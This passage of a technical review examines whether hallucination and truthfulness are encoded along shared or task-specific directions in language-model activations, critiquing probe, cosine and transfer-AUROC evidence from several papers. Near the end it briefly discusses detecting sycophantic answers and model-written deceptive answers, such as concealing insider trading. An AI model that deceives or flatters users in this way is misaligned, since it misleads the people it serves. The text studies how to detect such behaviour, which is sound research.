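The comparison with the mean difference is weaker evidence than it looks. In Gemma-2-9B, one vector in each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, and all the others had similarities below 0.00000001 in absolute value. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.013. A search that ignored the mean difference would almost never find vectors so close to perpendicular to it, so the procedure itself probably forced them to be perpendicular, in which case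 their lack of alignment isn't a finding about the model.

Some of the directions may also affect whether the model answers "Yes" rather than its judgement of truth. A vector that made "Yes" more likely after any question would satisfy both conditions about true and false statements. When Yu and colleagues allowed any word, the models sometimes replied with the Spanish "Sí" or the German "Nein", so the effect isn't tied to particular English words. But those are still yes-or-no answers. Asking whether each statement is false would distinguish the two possibilities, because a direction for truth should then push the answer the other way.

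Yu and colleagues found no useful cone for the sentiment of film reviews. This counts in favour of their method because it shows that the search can fail. Their results show that several perpendicular directions can change a model's stated judgement of simple facts, but not that the model normally uses those directions to make the judgement, or that they would reduce hallucination in its free-form answers.

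### Single directions against whole components

Liu and colleagues found that, in vision-language models, two methods that acted along a single direction changed the hallucination rate by 4.1 and 0.8 percentage points, while scaling the output of whole components changed it by 7.4. They take the gap as a sign that the hallucination signal occupies several directions.

Scaling a component changes everything it adds to the hidden state, including information about the picture unrelated to hallucination. The larger effect of scaling could come from additional hallucination directions or from making the model less likely to say "yes" to any question. The effects of two single-direction methods also differed fivefold, so the choice of direction, or of how to apply it, matters a great deal even when only one is used.

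A better comparison would keep the same components and scale only the part of their output that lies in the top *k* directions, starting with one and increasing *k* until the effect matched that of scaling their whole output. It would also need random sets of *k* directions with similar variance as a control, and a check that the models still answered "yes" when the object was in the picture.

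## Different datasets: whether one direction serves every kind of hallucination

Researchers usually train and test a hallucination probe on the same dataset, but a detector in everyday use has to handle many kinds of questions and errors. A probe trained on one dataset is likely to work on others only if the model encodes hallucination along the same direction in all of them.

### Cosine similarity and transfer AUROC

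Cosine similarity is the dot product of two unit vectors. It is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Transfer AUROC is the AUROC of a probe trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B without refitting.

For mean differences, the two measures are closely linked. Let *u* be the unit vector along A's mean difference, and let δ be B's mean difference. The gap between B's class averages along *u* is

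u · δ = |δ| × cosine similarity

If the scores are roughly normal, the sign of the cosine therefore determines whether the transfer AUROC is above or below 0.5. How far it is from 0.5 also depends on how noisy B's activations are along *u*. If they are as noisy there as along B's own mean difference, the separation is multiplied by the cosine. With a cosine of 0.12, a separation of 1.5 standard deviations would fall to 0.18, and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.55.

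### One dimension per dataset, many dimensions overall

Suppose the classes in each dataset are three standard deviations apart along a single direction, the noise is equally large in all directions, and any two datasets' directions have the same cosine similarity. The directions for six datasets then span six dimensions unless that cosine is 1, but averaging them still gives one probe that can be used on all six datasets. The table gives the AUROC of such a probe.

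| Cosine between any two datasets | Train on 1, test on a new one | Train on 3, test on a new one | Train on 6, test on a new one | Train on 40, test on a new one | Train on 6, test on one of the 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

In the top row, the datasets have nothing in common, yet a single probe scores 0.81 on each of the six it was trained on. A high score on the training datasets therefore doesn't show that they share a direction. The evidence is much stronger when the probe succeeds on a dataset left out of training.

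The other rows show why low cosines between the datasets' directions don't rule out a shared direction. Each dataset's direction can be the sum of a shared component and one specific to that dataset. Averaging many directions mostly cancels the dataset-specific components and leaves the shared one, so transfer improves with the number of training datasets.

Earlier small-scale results are consistent with this. Vicidomini's single axis performed much worse than a full probe when he mixed two sources of statements, and negation alone can reverse a truth direction.

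### Types of hallucination or quirks of a dataset

Lee and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the mean differences of their three datasets. They also split TruthfulQA into two halves that shared no question categories and compared the halves. They report absolute values, so the table doesn't show whether any two directions pointed opposite ways.

| Compared | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
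|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA and HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.142 | 0.126 | 0.108 |
| TruthfulQA and FaithDial | 0.154 | 0.139 | 0.121 |
| HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial | 0.098 | 0.087 | 0.075 |
| Two halves of TruthfulQA | 0.842 | 0.849 | 0.855 |

The average is 0.116 between datasets and 0.849 within TruthfulQA. Lee and colleagues infer that different types of hallucination have different directions, and that dataset quirks, such as formatting and labelling conventions, are not the main cause of the gap.

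The comparison can't separate these explanations, because the two halves of TruthfulQA share a type of error, a prompt format and a way of writing correct and incorrect answers. If TruthfulQA's incorrect answers had a distinctive style that the other datasets lacked, the table would look the same. The split does show that question topic has little effect on the direction. To isolate the type of hallucination, researchers would need to compare one type across two formats, or two types in one format.

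The table also gives some evidence against their inference. HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial have the lowest cosine in all three models, even though both consist of dialogue replies and their errors seem more like each other than like the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. If the type of error determined the direction, these two datasets should have the highest cosine.

Comparing directions from different layers probably doesn't explain the low cosines. Such directions can differ even for the same data, and in Llama and Mistral the best layer varied with the dataset. But in Qwen the best layer was 18 for every dataset, and Qwen has the lowest cosines.

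Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between cosine similarity and transfer AUROC over six combinations of training and test dataset. The cosine is the same whichever dataset comes first, so the six combinations give only three cosine values, one for each pair of datasets.

Lee and colleagues also adapted Mistral-7B probes to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples from it. The adapted probes averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for ordinary probes trained on the target dataset. They describe this as rapid recovery, but 500 labels should achieve more. The adapted probes scored 0.694 and 0.716 when TruthfulQA was the target, whereas Cho and colleagues reached about 0.90 in Qwen2-7B by training from scratch on 400 TruthfulQA answers. The models and classifiers differ, but the gap suggests that starting from another dataset's probe did not help.

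### A probe that ranks answers backwards

Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on HaluEval's question-answering examples. The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, so they tended to rank correct answers as more likely to be wrong than hallucinated ones. Probes trained on HaluEval itself scored about 0.98. The two datasets' directions had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08, and Cho and colleagues conclude that HaluEval's signal is present but lies in a different direction.

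An unrelated direction would score about 0.5. Flipping the probe's sign turns 0.18 into 0.82, so the TruthfulQA direction separates HaluEval's two classes fairly well, but with the labels reversed. This relationship can't be seen from the small cosine alone.

The relationship may have little to do with truth. A probe on even the smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.977 when trained and tested on HaluEval, but only 0.579 on SciQ's science questions and 0.546 on CommonsenseQA. A model with such low scores on those questions is unlikely to encode the knowledge needed to identify HaluEval's errors, so its HaluEval probe probably detects how the answers are written. If a stylistic feature goes with correct answers in TruthfulQA and with hallucinated ones in HaluEval, a probe that relies on it in one dataset will get the labels backwards in the other.

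### What joint training restores

Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of their main transfer test. They compared a probe trained only on TruthfulQA with one trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. The table gives average results for SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. The last column, calculated from a separate table in the paper, gives the results for probes trained on the target dataset itself.

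| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on the three other datasets | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

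In the five instruction-tuned models, probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66, while jointly trained probes scored between 0.73 and 0.91. In Qwen2-7B, the joint probe scored within 0.03 of probes trained on the target dataset. Joint training never included the target dataset, so the joint probe must have learned something the datasets share.

Some of the individual numbers are uncertain. For Qwen2-1.5B, the transfer scores in the detailed breakdown average 0.647, not 0.532, which would reduce the gain from 0.316 to about 0.20. Mistral's transfer scores varied by about 0.20 between random seeds.

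The reason joint training helped is also unclear. The joint probe tested on SciQ was trained partly on CommonsenseQA and FEVER, and either dataset alone might have transferred well to SciQ. For probes trained on a single dataset, Cho and colleagues report transfer results only from TruthfulQA, which may be an unusually poor source. They also asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. This score reached 0.93 to 0.95 on the other three datasets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit confident mistakes. On the other three, a probe could do well by detecting which answer the model rates as likely to be correct. A direction that encodes this rating would transfer among those three datasets but be little use on TruthfulQA.

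Restricting the probe to a few components also improved transfer. In Qwen2-7B, a probe trained on TruthfulQA with all dimensions scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. With five PLS components, it scored 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. Cho and colleagues conclude that noise in the full activations obscures a shared signal. It could also be that the full probe relied on noise correlations specific to its training set.

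### The case for task-specific directions

All of these transfer tests used prepared answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used answers that the models generated, and had another language model judge whether each was correct. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven datasets, which cover general factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic problems (SVAMP and GSM8K).

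Azizian and colleagues' probes transferred reasonably well among the three sets of factual questions, but most other combinations did much worse than a probe trained on the target dataset. The cosine similarity between the probes' weight vectors was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ and below 0.5 for most other pairs. The transfer results agree with earlier work by Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2025), who found that error detectors trained on one question-answering dataset failed on others.

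They call these other pairs nearly orthogonal, which overstates the result. A cosine just under 0.5 is an angle of just over 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in a space this large are almost exactly perpendicular, so many of these pairs could share a substantial component. Cosine similarity also explained only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC a probe lost on a new task.

Two tests with several datasets give stronger evidence for their position. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, and its AUROC dropped substantially in every case. Then they used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted combination of the other six weight vectors. This combination also did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task, so the best direction for that task lies at least partly outside the space the other six span. A shared direction could still exist inside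 that space, because a probe trained on the seventh task can also use features specific to that task.

They also tried a nonlinear detector that routes each activation to one or more of 16 small neural networks. On a task left out of training, it did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, so using a linear classifier doesn't alone explain the failure.

Some of their other arguments are weaker:

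- Probes with an L1 penalty used mostly different coordinates for different tasks, with an overlap below 15% for most pairs. But such selections are unstable even within one dataset.
- Adding up the seven weight vectors worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. They argue that the sum would have done badly if the directions overlapped. That holds only for directions that oppose each other, because adding similar vectors gives another similar vector.
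- In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the tasks formed separate clusters. But a shift that affects a task's correct and incorrect answers equally doesn't change the AUROC within that task. It only makes it harder to choose one threshold for all tasks.

Poor transfer makes probes unreliable for screening answers on a new task. When probes were trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh, they accepted 34% of wrong answers on average and only 52% of correct ones at the usual threshold. With a more cautious method of setting the threshold, they accepted 9% of wrong answers, but only 24% of correct ones.

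### The case for a shared direction alongside specific ones

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model has directions at every level of generality. Some work for almost any kind of falsehood, some for a few related kinds and some for only one. A probe trained on a single dataset mixes them, so it can transfer badly even if a general direction exists.

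They build on an earlier paper, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024). They say its probes lost about 25% in accuracy on other datasets when trained on one, but transferred reliably when trained on more than 40 varied datasets. This contrasts with Azizian and colleagues' result from six training tasks, as one would expect if the shared part is small and takes many datasets to isolate. The tasks, models and labels also differ, so the number of datasets may not be the only reason.

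Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and judgements about everyday ethics. They added a set of sycophantic answers, in which the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Most of their tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

Probes trained on any of the five types transferred well to the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, little better than guessing. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each, and Ying and colleagues take this as confirmation that a general direction exists.

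The transfer between individual types of statement is good evidence that all five share a direction. The joint probe is much weaker evidence that sycophancy shares it too, because the probe's training data included sycophantic answers. A weighted sum of two unrelated directions could do equally well, particularly since each dataset was almost perfectly separable. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

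They also included a dataset that shows how much a transfer score can depend on the labels. They asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, then labelled true statements as lies because those statements went against the user's request. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. This is lower than the sycophancy result, but mostly because the labels were reversed. With its sign flipped, the probe would score about 0.72, so it had learned something related to truth.

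To look for domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed several general directions from the activations and then trained a new probe on each domain. These probes remained accurate on their own domain but were close to chance on the others, which is good evidence that each domain has some information of its own. They also used LEACE to erase one type of truth and retrained probes on the remaining types. The new probes still transferred to some domains but no longer to others, so different groups of domains seem to share different directions.

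How much the domains share also depends on how the model was trained. Probes trained on factual statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For Llama-8B, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with a much stronger L2 penalty.

A general direction can also be good for detection but poor for control. On factual questions in Llama-8B, steering along most of the specific directions raised the odds of the correct answer relative to an incorrect one, by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered them by about 7%.

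These results also bear on Lee and colleagues' inference about types. Four of Ying and colleagues' five types of truth came from the same text generator and used the same prompt, and the probes transferred well among them. Changing the type while keeping the format fixed therefore had little effect. However, the probes also transferred to the ethics examples, which used a different format, and none of the five types involves faithfulness to a source, so the question remains open.

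### Why a plain cosine can mislead

Ying and colleagues found almost perfect transfer between some probes whose weight vectors were nearly perpendicular. A probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world, although the cosine between the two weight vectors was near zero. To compare probes, they therefore use a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data:

weighted cosine = w_AᵀS w_B / (√(w_AᵀS w_A) · √(w_BᵀS w_B))

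Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weight vectors, and S is the covariance matrix of all the activations in the test dataset, with both classes pooled. If S were the identity matrix, the formula would give the plain cosine.

The formula's numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and its denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations. The weighted cosine is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores.

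Two invented examples show how far it can differ from the plain cosine:

- An activation has one coordinate with variance 1 and a thousand with variance 0.0001. Two probes both give the first coordinate a weight of 1, and give each of the others an unrelated random weight of about 0.1. The random weights dominate the length of both vectors, so the plain cosine is only about 0.09. But they barely affect the scores, which have a correlation of 0.999.
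- An activation has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 100. One probe uses the weights (1, 0.2) and the other uses (1, −0.2). The plain cosine is 0.92, but the correlation between the scores is −0.6.

The first example is more relevant here. Ying and colleagues report that their activations have an effective dimension below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and they trained their probes with a weak regularization penalty. Chance weights on low-variance directions could therefore make two probes look unrelated even if they give almost the same scores. A stronger penalty would probably have made the probes' weight vectors more similar.

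Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Ying and colleagues found similar results in simulations but left explaining the close fit to future work.

Much of it follows from the formula. If w_B is the best linear direction for the test data, the correlation between probe A's scores and the labels equals the weighted cosine times the correlation between probe B's scores and the labels. Suppose B's scores are normally distributed and separate the classes by 3.5 standard deviations. Weighted cosines of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 then correspond to transfer AUROCs of 0.50, 0.62, 0.75, 0.89 and 0.99, so AUROC rises almost linearly with the weighted cosine.

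The high figure therefore means that a probe transfers when it agrees with a probe trained on the target, which itself almost reproduces the target's labels. Comparing the two probes is useful for diagnosing a failure but can't predict one on unlabelled data, because computing w_B requires labels from the target.

The weighted cosine weakens one of Azizian and colleagues' arguments, since low plain cosines between weight vectors may partly reflect noise. It doesn't change their transfer results, which they measured directly. The problem is less serious for Lee and colleagues because they used mean differences, for which the plain cosine is directly linked to transfer, as described above. But they compare their average cosine of 0.116 with a baseline of 0.013 for random directions in about 4,000 dimensions. If mean differences mostly fall within about 100 dimensions, two unrelated ones would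 typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.08. In that case, their datasets may share almost nothing along these directions.

### Layers, tasks and prompts

The choice of layer can also make two tasks look more or less alike. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes on early to middle layers could separate true from false statements about cities. For arithmetic, and for counting matches among five or six cities, the separation appeared only in much later layers. For counting matches among two cities, it appeared in the early to middle layers, probably because the model can compare two facts without counting.

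Someone who compared a city probe with an arithmetic probe at an early layer might therefore conclude that the model uses different truth directions, when the model had not computed whether the sum was right by that layer.

The directions also become consistent across layers at different rates. For simple facts, probe directions differed among early layers but were much more alike among later ones. Arithmetic and the harder counting tasks showed the same pattern more weakly. Azizian and colleagues examined only the last layer and one at 75% depth, while Ying and colleagues chose layer 33 of 80 because probes transferred best there. Some of their disagreement could come from this difference in layers.

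Poulis and colleagues found that truth probes also generalised much less well when judging a statement took several steps, even across city tasks that all drew on the same kind of knowledge. Asking the model whether a statement was correct could improve the probes' transfer to factual tasks. A probe may therefore fail to transfer because the model hasn't evaluated the statement, rather than because it represents that kind of truth elsewhere.

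### From prepared answers to the model's own

Lee and colleagues ran a pilot on answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated to TruthfulQA questions. They counted 447 of the 817 answers as factual and 370 as hallucinated. The mean difference learned from prepared answers scored 0.477 on the generated answers, and its cosine similarity with the mean difference of the generated answers was −0.095.

With this many examples, chance alone would move an AUROC by about 0.02, so 0.477 is no different from guessing. Lee and colleagues compare it with the 0.943 that a full probe scored on prepared answers. A fairer comparison is with the mean difference alone, which averaged about 0.82 on prepared TruthfulQA answers in their base models.

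The pilot's results also include no score for a probe trained on the generated answers. If such a probe did badly too, the pilot would show that the signal is weak in generated text, not that it points in a new direction. A weak signal would also make the second mean difference mostly noise, so its cosine with the first would be near zero whether or not the direction had changed.

If the pilot result holds up, it counts against their explanation of the low cosines between datasets. The benchmark and questions stayed the same, and the errors were presumably similar, yet the cosine was as close to zero as it was between datasets. This would suggest that the source of the answers affects the direction at least as much as the type of hallucination does.

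Generated answers do contain a signal that can transfer between datasets. Azizian and colleagues' probes for generated answers transferred between TriviaQA and NQ. Lee and colleagues cite *DRIFT* (2026), by Rohan Bhatnagar and colleagues, which reports a detector that generalises across datasets of free-form answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that such a detector can succeed by weighting several directions, even if the datasets' mean-difference directions are perpendicular.

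Ying and colleagues' probes were trained on prepared statements but transferred to some tests in which the model wrote its own deceptive answers, such as answers concealing insider trading. In those tests the model had been given a reason to lie and probably had the correct information. A model that hallucinates an answer to a trivia question may lack that information, so a direction that separates true from false statements about facts the model has learned may not detect the error.
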